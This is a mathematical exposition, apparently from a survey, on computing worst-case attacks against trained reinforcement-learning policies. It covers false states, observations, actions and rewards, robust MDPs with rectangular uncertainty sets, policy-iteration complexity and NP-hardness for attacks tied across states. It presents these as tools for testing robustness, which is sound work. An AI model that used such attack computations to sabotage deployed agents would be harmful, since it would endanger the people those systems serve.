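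The attacker therefore learns more as the step goes on. If the victim chooses its actions at random, the attacker sees which action the victim has drawn before deciding whether to change it, so it can replace the action only if it isn't already damaging.

The allowed set can depend on what has happened so far in the step, so it takes the form $B(s)$, $B(s,o)$, $B(s,o,a)$ or $B(s,o,a,r)$. To rule out one kind of attack, a tester puts only the true value in the corresponding set. If only observation attacks remain and the victim sees the state directly, the problem is the one Russo and Proutiere solved.

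Testing each kind of attack separately can miss failures that occur only when attacks are combined. Suppose a car on a cliff road has steering settings 0, 1 and 2, and only setting 2 sends it over the edge. Without an attack, the victim policy chooses 0. The worst allowed false observation makes it choose 1, and an attacker with access to the steering can raise the chosen setting by at most 1. Either attack alone results in setting 1, which keeps the car on the road, but both together result in setting 2, which sends it over the edge.

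### The enlarged state set

To turn this into an MDP, McMahan and colleagues let the attacker's state record what has happened since the step began. The attacker's state is $s$ at the state moment, $(s,o)$ at the observation moment, $(s,o,a)$ at the action moment and $(s,o,a,r)$ at the reward moment. The attack MDP has a state for every such combination, with $o$ drawn from the set of observations $O$ and $r$ from the set of possible reward values $\mathcal R$.

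The transitions follow the four moments. Here $q(r\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reward $r$.

| Attacker's state | Attacker's choice | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $\hat s$ | $(\hat s,o)$ | $Z(o\mid\hat s)$ |
| $(s,o)$ | $\hat o$ | $(s,\hat o,a)$ | $\pi(a\mid\hat o)$ |
| $(s,o,a)$ | $\hat a$ | $(s,o,\hat a,r)$ | $q(r\mid s,\hat a)$ |
| $(s,o,a,r)$ | $\hat r$ | $s'$ | $P(s'\mid s,a)$ |

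Each change overwrites the original value, so the last row uses the action that the environment carried out. Overwriting also means that $(s,\hat o,a)$ does not record whether $\hat o$ was the true observation, so a rule such as "alter at most one thing per step" needs an extra bit in the state.

The attacker collects a reward $g(s,a,\hat r)$ at the reward moment and nothing at the other three. If $g=-\hat r$, the attacker aims to minimize the reward the victim receives. The construction also works for other choices of $g$, which can represent aims such as making the victim imitate a particular policy.

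If there are no reward attacks, the four moments fit into one equation for the worst-case value:

$$W(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_o Z(o\mid\hat s)\min_{\hat o\in B(\hat s,o)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat o)\min_{\hat a\in B(\hat s,\hat o,a)}\Big[r(\hat s,\hat a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid\hat s,\hat a)\,W(s')\Big].$$

Each minimum is a choice the attacker makes, and each sum before it averages over something the attacker sees before making that choice. Value iteration can evaluate the equation from the inside out. With 100 states, 100 observations and 4 actions, one round takes a little over a million operations.

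### Counting the states

The number of states in the attack MDP is

$$|S|+|S||O|+|S||O||A|+|S||O||A||\mathcal R|\ \le\ 4\,|S||O||A||\mathcal R|.$$

McMahan and colleagues omit the factor of 4, which makes their bound slightly too small. With 100 states, 100 observations, 4 actions and 3 reward values, their bound is 120,000 and the true count is 170,100. The number of attack states is still polynomial in the input's length. An explicit description of the environment contains a table of $|S||O|$ observation probabilities and a table of $|S||A||\mathcal R|$ reward probabilities. The product of the two tables' sizes is at least $|S||O||A||\mathcal R|$, so the number of attack states is at most four times the square of the input's length.

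Their first proposition is that the most an attacker can achieve against a fixed policy equals the optimal value of the attack MDP, and any optimal deterministic policy for the attack MDP is an optimal attack. Their second proposition is that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time if the environment has finitely many reward values or if there are no reward attacks. The number of reward values matters because the attacker's state includes the reward, so an environment that adds Gaussian noise to its rewards would give the attack MDP infinitely many states. Without reward attacks, the attacker can drop the reward moment and use the expected reward instead.

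An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn an optimal attack by watching the victim and intervening. The second proposition also bounds the number of samples needed by a polynomial. Carrying out the finished attack takes very little memory, because the attacker only has to store the current $s$, $o$, $a$ and $r$ until the next step begins.

The paper's appendix gives a much smaller attack MDP, whose states are just $S$, for a deterministic victim in a fully observable environment with deterministic rewards. But this MDP allows the attacker only one change per step, which rules out the combined attack on the car. To include such attacks, it has to let the attacker combine changes in a single move.

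### Where to apply the discount

The attack MDP takes four moves for every step of the original environment. If each move were discounted by $\gamma$, rewards would lose value four times too fast. McMahan and colleagues therefore discount each move by $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that the total discount over four moves is $\gamma$.

This creates two small problems. First, the first reward arrives after three discounted moves, so every value is too small by a factor of $\gamma^{3/4}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, an attack worth 10 appears to be worth 9.24. The factor is the same for every attack, so the optimal attack does not change, but the equality in the first proposition holds only after dividing by this factor. Second, $\gamma^{1/4}$ is usually irrational, as it is for $\gamma=0.9$ (0.97400…), and exact linear programming needs rational coefficients.

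Both problems disappear if the attack MDP discounts by $\gamma$ at the reward moment and by 1 at the other three. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) defines MDPs whose discount depends on the transition, and weights each later reward by the product of the discounts along the path to it. In the attack MDP, the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by $\gamma$, and so on, as in the original environment. The linear program then contains only 1, $\gamma$ and numbers from the tables.

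Software that expects a single discount factor below 1 can still solve this version. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) studies a rescaling that turns models with varying discounts into ordinary ones. Applied to the attack MDP at $\gamma=0.9$, it divides the values at the state, observation, action and reward moments by 40, 39, 38 and 37, respectively. Each divisor is the discounted number of moments remaining, including the current one. Adding one state where nothing further happens then gives an ordinary MDP with discount factor $39/40=0.975$, which is close to $0.9^{1/4}$ but rational.

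Policy iteration also remains strongly polynomial in the attack MDP when $\gamma$ is fixed. *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (Akian and Gaubert, 2013) proves this guarantee for discounts that vary by state, as long as the discounted transition matrices of all policies have spectral radius below some fixed constant less than 1. The spectral radius measures how fast repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks values in the long run. In the attack MDP it is $\gamma^{1/4}$ for every attack, so the condition holds. Although $\gamma^{1/4}$ can be irrational, the algorithm never has to compute it, because it appears only in the analysis.

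### What a false reward can change

A policy that has finished training usually ignores the rewards it receives. Reporting a false reward to such a victim changes neither its next action nor the next state, as the last row of the transition table shows. The attacker therefore doesn't need to plan ahead at the reward moment, and its best choice is the allowed value that maximises $g$. The set of reward values also doesn't have to be finite if the attacker can compute the expected result of the best false report for each state, observation and action. That number can then replace the whole reward moment.

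To measure the harm to a victim's real performance, a tester should exclude reward attacks and count true rewards. If the score is the reported reward, an attacker can ruin the score of a victim that is working perfectly. Including reward attacks can also hide the worst real damage. Suppose an attacker can send the victim down one of two routes. The first earns a true reward of 1, which the attacker can report as −10, and the second earns a true reward of 0, which the attacker can't falsify. An attacker who minimises the reported reward picks the first route, although the second does more real harm.

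Reward attacks matter more when the victim's actions depend on the rewards it receives. For example, a fixed policy might repeat its last action after a high reward and switch after a low one. A false reward then changes the victim's next action, so the attacker's state must include the victim's memory of that reward.

### Linear models

Some environments with very many states have a simple structure that an algorithm can exploit. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study *linear MDPs*, in which a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, called features, summarises each state and action. Transitions and rewards are linear in the features:

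$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu(s')\rangle,\qquad r(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. They prove that the expected return from an action, under any later policy, is linear in the same features. A learner therefore needs to estimate only $d$ numbers for each step of an episode, and the running time of their algorithm does not depend on the number of states.

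McMahan and colleagues argue that splitting the step preserves this structure for the attacker. When a whole step is a single transition, as in the attack MDP for false observations, its probabilities contain products of $\pi$ and $P$, which they describe as quadratic. After the split, each transition involves only one distribution, such as $\pi$ at the observation moment or $P$ at the reward moment. They conclude that if the environment and the policy are both linear, with $d(M)$ and $d(\pi)$ features, the attack MDP is linear with at most $\max\{d(\pi),d(M)\}+1$ features, including one extra for the attacker's reward.

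That bound is wrong under the usual definition of a linear MDP, because the proof does not account for the information that the attacker's state carries from one moment to the next. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the definition in matrix form, which shows that the transition table of a linear MDP with $d$ features can have at most $d$ linearly independent rows. Suppose an environment has 100 states, one observation, one action, a constant reward, and a next state drawn uniformly at random. One feature is enough to describe the environment and one is enough for the policy, so under the bound the attack MDP should need at most 2. But at the observation moment, $(s,o)$ always leads to $(s,o,a)$ with the same $s$. The 100 possible values of $s$ therefore lead to 100 different next states, which gives 100 independent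 rows, so the attack MDP needs at least 100 features. The features in the proof leave out $s$ at this point, so they assign positive probability to next states with the wrong $s$. McMahan's (2025) dissertation, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, repeats the proof unchanged.

The attacker can still exploit linearity, and doesn't need to split the step to do so. For observation attacks in a fully observable environment, let

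$$\bar\phi(s,\bar s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\,\phi(s,a)$$

be the average features of the actions that the victim might take in $s$ when it sees $\bar s$. The probability of moving to $s'$ is then $\langle\bar\phi(s,\bar s),\mu(s')\rangle$, so the attack MDP is linear with the original $d$ features. The product of $\pi$ and $P$ causes no trouble, because the definition lets features depend on the state and the attacker's choice in any way. The policy doesn't have to be linear either.

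The same idea extends to state and action attacks. In the equation for $W$, the expression in square brackets equals $\langle\phi(\hat s,\hat a),w\rangle$, where

$$w=\theta+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,W(s').$$

So $d$ numbers tell the attacker everything about the future that the current choice requires.

Finding the best perturbation can still take a long time, because the running time of the algorithm by Jin and colleagues is proportional to the number of actions, and the attacker's actions are the allowed perturbations. If the attacker can alter thousands of pixels independently, a small $d$ does not reduce the number of possible images.

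### Victims with memory

Suppose a robot reads a sign at the entrance to a building, uses one bit of memory to record which of two corridors is safe, and turns into that corridor 20 steps later. If an attacker falsifies the sign, the attack does no harm until the robot turns into the wrong corridor. The attacker's state must therefore include the victim's memory, as it did when the attacker could only falsify observations.

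In the construction by McMahan and colleagues, the victim's memory changes when it sees an observation, chooses an action or receives a reward. The victim stores the false observation and the false reward because it never receives the true ones. It also stores the action it chose, so its memory doesn't directly record when the attacker substitutes another.

Memory multiplies the number of attack states by the number of possible memory contents. The robot's single bit doubles the number of states, but $n$ bits can multiply it by $2^n$, which is about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for 64 bits. A policy written out as a table is just as large, so the attack MDP stays polynomial in the table's size, but it can be exponential in the size of a short program that uses the same memory. This method can therefore take exponential time on such a program, though that doesn't prove that attacking the program is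 hard. If the program only ever reaches a few of its possible memory contents, the attacker can ignore the rest.

Attacking several victims at once requires similarly heavy computation. McMahan and colleagues treat the group as one victim whose action is the list of everyone's actions. Ten victims with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and an explicit model of the environment needs a row for each joint action in every state.

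### A grid with lava

McMahan and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on a 10 by 10 grid. The victim starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps to reach the bottom-right corner. In each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay still. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and for each further step there, and loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the optimal policy collects a reward in each of the last three steps and has a value of 3.

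The attacker could interfere only in two regions, one at the top right and one at the bottom left, but could make any change there of the kind being tested. The victim's path ran through the top-right region. The optimal attacks had these results:

| Attack | Victim's value |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| State | 0 |
| Observation | −100 |
| Action | −160 |

None of the attacked victims reached the goal, so the values count only lava penalties. The observation attack made the victim enter lava five times and the action attack eight times. An attacker who can substitute any action can always do at least as much damage as one who can only falsify observations at the same moments, because they can impose whatever action a false observation would have caused. Falsifying observations can't always do as much damage as substituting actions, because a false observation can only trigger actions that the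 policy takes somewhere. A policy heading for the bottom-right corner rarely has a reason to move up or left, which probably explains the gap between −100 and −160.

The victim lost only the 3 points for the goal under the state attack, even though this attack looks the most powerful because it can put the victim anywhere. McMahan and colleagues explain that a victim placed in lava leaves at once. It can do this because the state attack comes before the observation, so the victim sees its true new position. The value of 0 also shows that the victim received no penalty for being placed in lava, because the environment penalized only moving into it.

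Both details come from the way the experiment was set up. If the environment had subtracted 20 from the reward for each step spent in lava, every such placement would have reduced the victim's total by 20. The timing also matters, because a state attack could instead come after the victim has chosen its action, as McMahan and colleagues note. The attacker could then wait for the victim to choose "right", place it just to the left of a lava cell, and let the move carry it in. The ranking in the table therefore applies to this grid and this timing, and a tester can't assume that state attacks are the mildest elsewhere.

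None of this was apparent from the unattacked value. Another route passes between the two regions and also earns 3, but the attacker can't affect a victim that follows it.

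## Changing the environment separately in each state

An attacker who can't change the victim's observations or actions may still be able to change what those actions lead to. For example, pouring oil on a road makes a self-driving car more likely to skid without tampering with its cameras or steering. In an MDP, this attacker changes the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, while the victim still sees the true state and acts as it was trained to.

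The same calculation is useful even without an attacker. Transition probabilities are often estimated from limited data, and a tester may want to know how badly a policy could do if the estimates are somewhat wrong. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites a study that compared the worst-case costs of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening. The problem is the same as for a trained victim because each guideline is a fixed policy.

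Both cases have a *nominal* model, which describes the environment as the tester believes it to be, and a set $\mathcal P$ of allowed alternatives. The worst-case value is the victim's lowest value across all environments in $\mathcal P$. Whether an algorithm can find it quickly depends mostly on the structure of $\mathcal P$.

### Rectangular sets

The probabilities of all next states, for one state and one action, form a *row* of the transition table. A set $\mathcal P$ is *rectangular by state*, or s-rectangular, if the attacker can choose the rows of each state without regard to its choices in other states:

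$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s\in S}\mathcal P_s,$$

where $\mathcal P_s$ contains the allowed combinations of rows for state $s$. The name comes from ordinary rectangles, in which the range of one coordinate does not depend on the other.

Grand-Clément tests whether a set of allowed environments is s-rectangular by mixing pairs of them. The set is s-rectangular exactly when copying the rows of some states from one allowed environment and the remaining rows from another always produces an allowed environment. The set passes if an attacker can oil each stretch of road separately, but not if the weather makes every stretch equally slippery. When a set fails, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for a fixed policy.

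A set is *rectangular by state-action pair*, or sa-rectangular, if the attacker can also choose the row of each action in a state independently:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s\in S}\prod_{a\in A}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

The three-state model from the introduction to MDPs shows the difference. From the start state, the agent moves to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0 and then returns. The first action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, and the attacker picks $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker's set of choices is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because making one action worse makes the other better. A victim that flips a coin between the actions reaches the good state with probability 0.5 whatever the attacker does, so its value stays at 2.37. If the attacker could set the two probabilities independently, it would set both to 0.1, and the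 victim's value would fall to 0.47.

The two definitions also differ in when the transition probabilities are chosen. Asadi and colleagues explain that an sa-rectangular set describes an environment that chooses them after the agent acts, based on the agent's action. With an s-rectangular set, the attacker may have to choose them before the victim draws its action. The distinction doesn't matter for a deterministic victim, because it uses only one row per state.

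### Allowed rows as the attacker's actions

Grand-Clément proves that for an s-rectangular set, finding the worst environment for a fixed policy amounts to solving another MDP. This attack MDP has the same states and discount factor as the original. In state $s$, the attacker's action is to choose $P_s$ from $\mathcal P_s$. The next state is then $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P_s(s'\mid a)$, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's expected reward.

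A deterministic policy for the attacker picks one element of $\mathcal P_s$ in every state. Because the set is rectangular, these policies correspond one-to-one with the allowed environments. As with observation attacks, the attacker's value is the negative of the victim's, so an optimal policy for the attacker gives a worst environment for the victim.

The worst-case Bellman equation is

$$W(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,W(s')\Big].$$

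For an sa-rectangular set, each term of the sum over actions depends on a different row, so the minimum can move inside:

$$W(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,W(s')\Big].$$

The attacker may have infinitely many actions here, because probabilities can vary continuously. The MDP theory still applies as long as each $\mathcal P_s$ is closed (includes its boundary), so that some row attains the minimum. A single environment is then the worst from every starting state.

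As with false observations, the attacker gains nothing by varying its choices over time. The worst-case value is therefore the same whether the nominal model has a fixed error or an attacker adjusts the environment as the victim acts.

### Finding the worst row

Value iteration converges as fast as it does for an ordinary MDP, but in each round the algorithm has to minimise a linear function over a set of rows for each state, rather than compare a short list of actions.

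Suppose a state has three possible next states, with nominal probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and worst-case values $(10, 4, 0)$. The attacker can move each probability by at most 0.1, and the total must remain 1. The nominal expected value of the next state is

$$0.5\times10+0.3\times4+0.2\times0=6.2.$$

The attacker moves 0.1 of probability from the best next state to the worst, which produces the row $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ and an expected value of 5.2. No other change helps, because the best state can't lose any more probability and the worst can't gain any more.

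For longer rows, the attacker sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst. When the best state can lose no more, the attacker takes from the next best, and when the worst can gain no more, the attacker gives to the next worst. The attacker stops when it would be taking from and giving to the same state. With nominal probabilities $(0.05, 0.45, 0.5)$ and the same values, the attacker moves all 0.05 from the best state and another 0.05 from the middle one to the worst. This leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.6)$ and lowers the expected value from 2.3 to 1.6.

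Behzadian, Petrik and Ho published a method of this kind in 2021, and Asadi and colleagues use a version that takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations for a row with $n$ next states, mostly for sorting. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the order is the same for every row, so the algorithm can sort once per round and then handle each row in time proportional to its length. A round then takes about as long as in an ordinary MDP.

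Other limits on the attacker lead to different minimisation problems. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, consider sets in which all the actions in a state share one limit on total deviation from the nominal rows. They give the cost of a round in which the algorithm also chooses the best action probabilities for the agent, so it does more than evaluate a fixed victim:

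| How the limit measures deviation | Cost of one round |
|---|---|
| No deviation allowed (ordinary MDP) | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ |
| Weighted sum of absolute changes | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert\log\lvert S\rvert$ |
| Weighted sum of squared changes | $\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert$ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert$ |

The figures omit logarithmic factors that depend on the desired accuracy. In information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

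For curved sets, the accuracy can't be perfect. Suppose three equally likely next states have values 2, 1 and 0, and the squared changes to their probabilities can add up to at most 0.01. The lowest expected value is $1-0.1\sqrt2$, which is irrational although every number in the problem is rational. As Ho and colleagues point out, a numerical algorithm can only approximate such an answer.

The allowed sets don't have to be convex. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, which is the set with all weighted averages of its members added. A list of ten allowed rows therefore gives the same worst-case value as the polytope with those rows as its corners.

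Rectangularity alone does not make the problem easy. Suppose that, for each next state $i$, the attacker can move either a fixed amount $w_i$ of its probability to a worthless state or none, and the total moved can't exceed some limit. Choosing the most damaging changes to even a single row is then the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity), which is NP-hard. If every allowed row were listed, finding the worst one would be trivial, but the list could be exponentially long.

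### One linear program for the whole attack

When the attacker can move each probability within a fixed range, a linear program can find the exact worst-case value. Let $\ell(s')$ and $u(s')$ be the lowest and highest probabilities allowed for next state $s'$, and write $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. Linear programming duality gives

$$\min_p\sum_{s'}p(s')W(s')=\max_{\lambda}\Big[\lambda+\sum_{s'}\Big(\ell(s')\,[W(s')-\lambda]_+-u(s')\,[\lambda-W(s')]_+\Big)\Big].$$

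Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve. States worth more than $\lambda$ keep at least their lowest allowed probability, and states worth less get at most their highest. In the example with values $(10, 4, 0)$, setting $\lambda=4$ gives

$$4+0.4\times6-0.3\times4=5.2,$$

which proves that the row $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ is optimal.

Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case value maximises $\sum_s v(s)$ among all vectors $v$ for which each $v(s)$ is at most the right-hand side of the worst-case Bellman equation. That right-hand side contains a minimum over infinitely many rows. Replacing the minimum with the maximum over $\lambda$ turns the problem into one linear program. This program has an extra variable $\lambda$ for each row, and two more variables for each next state to represent the terms in $[\cdot]_+$. Its size is polynomial in the size of the tables,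 so an attacker can compute the worst environment in polynomial time for any rational discount factor, even if the victim randomises. The same approach works for any sa-rectangular set described by a list of linear inequalities.

### Strongly polynomial policy iteration

In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues proved that policy iteration also finds the exact answer, and that it runs in strongly polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed. Their result covers $L_\infty$ sets, or boxes, which are sa-rectangular sets where each probability in a row can change by at most $\delta$. The value of $\delta$ can differ between rows.

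Ye's theorem for ordinary MDPs would apply if each corner of a box were treated as a separate action for the attacker, but a box can have exponentially many corners. If a row has 20 equally likely next states and the attacker can change each probability by up to 0.01, the box has 184,756 corners, because the attacker can raise any ten of the probabilities and lower the other ten. With 100 next states there are about $10^{29}$. Ye's bound grows with the number of actions, so it becomes exponential too.

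Behzadian and colleagues overlooked this problem in their 2021 paper. They claimed without proof that a polynomial bound for box-shaped sets follows from a theorem by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick about two-player turn-based games. Asadi and colleagues found two gaps. The claim was about s-rectangular sets, but the only known translation into such games starts from sa-rectangular ones. That translation also adds one action for every corner, so the game can be exponentially larger than the original problem. These gaps don't affect the fast method for minimising a single row.

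The new proof has two steps. The first, the one that matters for attacks, deals with *robust Markov chains*, in which the environment chooses rows from boxes but the agent has no decisions to make. A victim with a fixed deterministic policy has no decisions to make either, so the theorem covers attacks on it directly. The second step uses the first as a subroutine to find the agent's best policy.

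In a robust Markov chain, policy iteration computes the victim's values in the current environment, replaces each state's row of transition probabilities with the worst one for those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Asadi and colleagues measure progress by the transfers of probability that the attacker has yet to make. To match the optimal row in state $s$, the attacker may still have to move some probability from a better next state to a worse one. The importance of that transfer is the probability moved times the difference between the two states' worst-case values.

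With $n$ states, the distance between the current attack and the optimal one is at least $\gamma$ times the importance of the largest remaining transfer, and at most $n^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times it. Policy iteration shrinks this distance by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. So after slightly more than

$$L=\log_\gamma\frac{1-\gamma}{2n^2}$$

rounds, the amount of probability in that transfer must have fallen by at least half. Otherwise that transfer alone would keep the attack too far from the optimum. For 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is about 116.

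The structure of the rows limits how many times a transfer can be halved, however many digits the numbers have. After the sort-and-shift method has run, every probability in a row except at most one has moved by exactly $\delta$ or reached 0 or 1, and the remaining one makes the total equal 1. The amount left to transfer is therefore a sum of a few fixed numbers, each multiplied by a small whole number. Asadi and colleagues prove that the first nonzero binary digit of such a sum can appear in only $O(n\log n)$ different positions. For example, adding or subtracting 1 and $2^{-1000}$ can give $2^{-1000}$, 1, or something very close to 1, but nothing near $2^{-500}$. Each halving moves the first nonzero digit to a new position, so each transfer can be halved only $O(n\log n)$ times. Shortly afterwards, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia independently found a stronger version of the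 theorem behind this count.

There are at most $n^3$ combinations of a state and two next states, so the total number of rounds is at most on the order of

$$n^4\log n\cdot\frac{\log\frac{1-\gamma}{n^2}}{\log\gamma}.$$

This bound is far too large to predict running times. For 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, it is tens of billions of rounds, ignoring constants, while 132 rounds are enough to reduce the initial error by a factor of a million. The bound matters because it doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have.

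The result does not apply directly to a victim that randomises, because averaging the boxes of several actions can produce a set that is not a box. The linear program still covers that case, and OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming can solve it in strongly polynomial time even without a fixed discount factor.

### False observations as changes to the environment

An observation attack fits the same framework. In its attack MDP, each observation $\bar s$ that the attacker may show the policy in state $s$ selects one row $\bar P(\cdot\mid s,\bar s)$ from a finite list, along with its expected reward. The list depends only on $s$, and the choice in one state does not restrict the choices in another, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular.

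In the four-state example from the discussion of observation attacks, the attacker can lie or tell the truth in each of $s_1$ and $s_2$. All four combinations are allowed, as the mixing test requires. The list of the attacker's options in each state can't grow exponentially, as the number of corners of a box can, because a table with $|S|$ states has at most $|S|$ states to report.

Researchers also rely on this structure when the tables are too large to write out. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) justifies freezing a trained victim and training a second neural network to attack it on the grounds that the attacker's problem is an MDP. The allowed false observations again depend only on the current true state.

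The attacks on actions and true states from the previous section also change transitions. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that any perturbation of the state or action amounts to a change in the transition function. For example, replacing action $a$ with $\hat a$ in state $s$ replaces the table's row for $(s, a)$ with the row for $(s, \hat a)$, and may also change the reward. If the allowed replacements depend only on $s$ and $a$, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

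However, an attacker who changes the environment directly can do things that no false observation can. In the four-state example, every action taken in $g$ leads back to $g$, so lying to the victim there has no effect and the state keeps its value of 10. If the attacker could instead move 0.1 of the probability from $g$ to $p$, the worst-case value of $g$ would satisfy

$$W(g)=1+0.9\,\big[0.9\,W(g)+0.1\times(-10)\big],$$

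which gives 0.53. A policy that is completely safe from false observations in a state can therefore still lose almost all of its value there to a small change in the environment.

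## Changes that are tied together across states

In all the polynomial-time results so far, the attacker chooses the change separately in each state. Many real changes are instead tied together across states. A camera knocked out of alignment shifts every image by the same amount, and a worn tyre grips less on every bend.

Treating tied changes as independent can make a policy look more fragile than it is. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of flipping a coin whose bias is unknown. If the probability of heads can vary independently from state to state, the coin's bias may depend on what the agent remembers, which is impossible for a real coin.

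### One distortion for every state

In the four-state example of an observation attack, the victim plays right in $s_1$ and up in $s_2$, and the attacker could falsify the observation in one state and leave it correct in the other. Suppose instead that the attacker must install a sensor in advance. The sensor either works properly or swaps $s_1$ and $s_2$ every time, so only two attacks are possible. The last column shows the result of the worst-case Bellman equation when it takes the minimum separately in each state.

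| Start | Working sensor | Swapping sensor | Minimum taken state by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 9.1 | 9 | −7.1 |
| $s_2$ | 9 | −9 | −9 |

The figure of −7.1 requires a true report in $s_1$ followed by a false one in $s_2$, and neither sensor produces that combination. The actual worst case from $s_1$ is 9.

The state-by-state minimum can be lower than the true minimum but never higher. Goh, Bayati and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Data uncertainty in Markov chains* for any convex, closed and bounded set of transition probabilities. If the state-by-state minimum is acceptable, a tester doesn't need to solve the harder problem. If it isn't, the policy may still be safe.

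With tied changes, the worst attack can also depend on where the victim starts, whereas rectangular sets always have one attack that is worst from every start. If playing right in $s_1$ gave a reward of only 0.5, the victim's return from $s_1$ would be 8.6 with the working sensor and 9 with the swapping sensor. The attacker would then install the working sensor if the victim starts in $s_1$ and the swapping sensor if it starts in $s_2$.

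Ties between states restrict only an attacker who has to commit before seeing the state. An attacker who could switch the fault on and off after seeing each state would again reduce the victim's value at $s_1$ to −7.1. Grand-Clément proves in general that if the attacker can choose again at every step after seeing the current state, the worst case is the same as if the choices in different states were independent.

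### A cycle through every vertex

A *Hamiltonian cycle* in a directed graph is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard. Goh and colleagues turn this question into one about a worst-case value, and Grand-Clément adapts their proof.

The states are the $n$ vertices of the graph. The victim has only one action in each state, so its policy is fixed. It starts at a vertex $s_0$ and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there, including at the start, and 0 everywhere else. The attacker chooses one matrix of transition probabilities for the whole episode, subject to

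$$P(s,s')\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s'}P(s,s')=1\ \text{ for every }s,\qquad \sum_{s}P(s,s')=1\ \text{ for every }s',$$

with $P(s,s')=0$ if the graph has no edge from $s$ to $s'$. The condition on rows holds for any transition matrix. The condition on columns ties the states together, because if one vertex sends more probability to $s'$, the others must send less. Without it, the attacker could send the victim into any loop that avoids $s_0$ and keep it there forever.

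Some graphs have no matrix that meets these conditions. A linear program can detect this in polynomial time, and such a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle.

Let $\tau$ be the number of steps the victim takes to return to $s_0$ for the first time. After each return the process starts afresh, so the victim's value satisfies $V=1+\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\,V$, which gives

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

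The attacker therefore wants the victim to return late, but the column condition limits the victim's mean return time. If the victim is equally likely to be at each vertex, that remains true one step later. In the long run it spends equal time at all the vertices it can reach from $s_0$. If there are $m$ of these, it is at $s_0$ for a fraction $1/m$ of the time, so its mean return time is $m$, which is at most $n$.

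For $0<\gamma<1$, the function $\gamma^x$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality says that its average is at least its value at the average:

$$\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\ \ge\ \gamma^{\mathbb E[\tau]}\ \ge\ \gamma^n,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad V\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the attacker can make the victim follow it with certainty. Then $\tau$ is always $n$, and the value is exactly $1/(1-\gamma^n)$.

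Conversely, suppose some allowed matrix gives this value. Both inequalities must then be equalities, which requires $\tau$ to equal $n$ every time. Any route from $s_0$ back to $s_0$ that has positive probability therefore has $n$ steps. If it visited some vertex twice before returning, the victim could skip the loop between the two visits and return sooner, also with positive probability, which contradicts $\tau=n$. The route therefore visits $n$ different vertices, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle.

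An algorithm that could decide whether the worst-case value is at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ would therefore decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Goh and colleagues require a rational discount factor, because otherwise a computer could not compare the two values exactly.

With $n=4$ and $\gamma=1/2$, a full cycle gives the victim a value of $1/(1-1/16)=16/15$, or about 1.067. A deterministic cycle of length three returns the victim to $s_0$ sooner, which raises the value to $8/7$, or about 1.143. If the graph has every possible edge, including edges from each vertex to itself, the attacker could send the victim to a random vertex at each step. The mean return time would be four, as in the full cycle, but the value would be 1.25, because the early returns add more to the value than the late ones take away.

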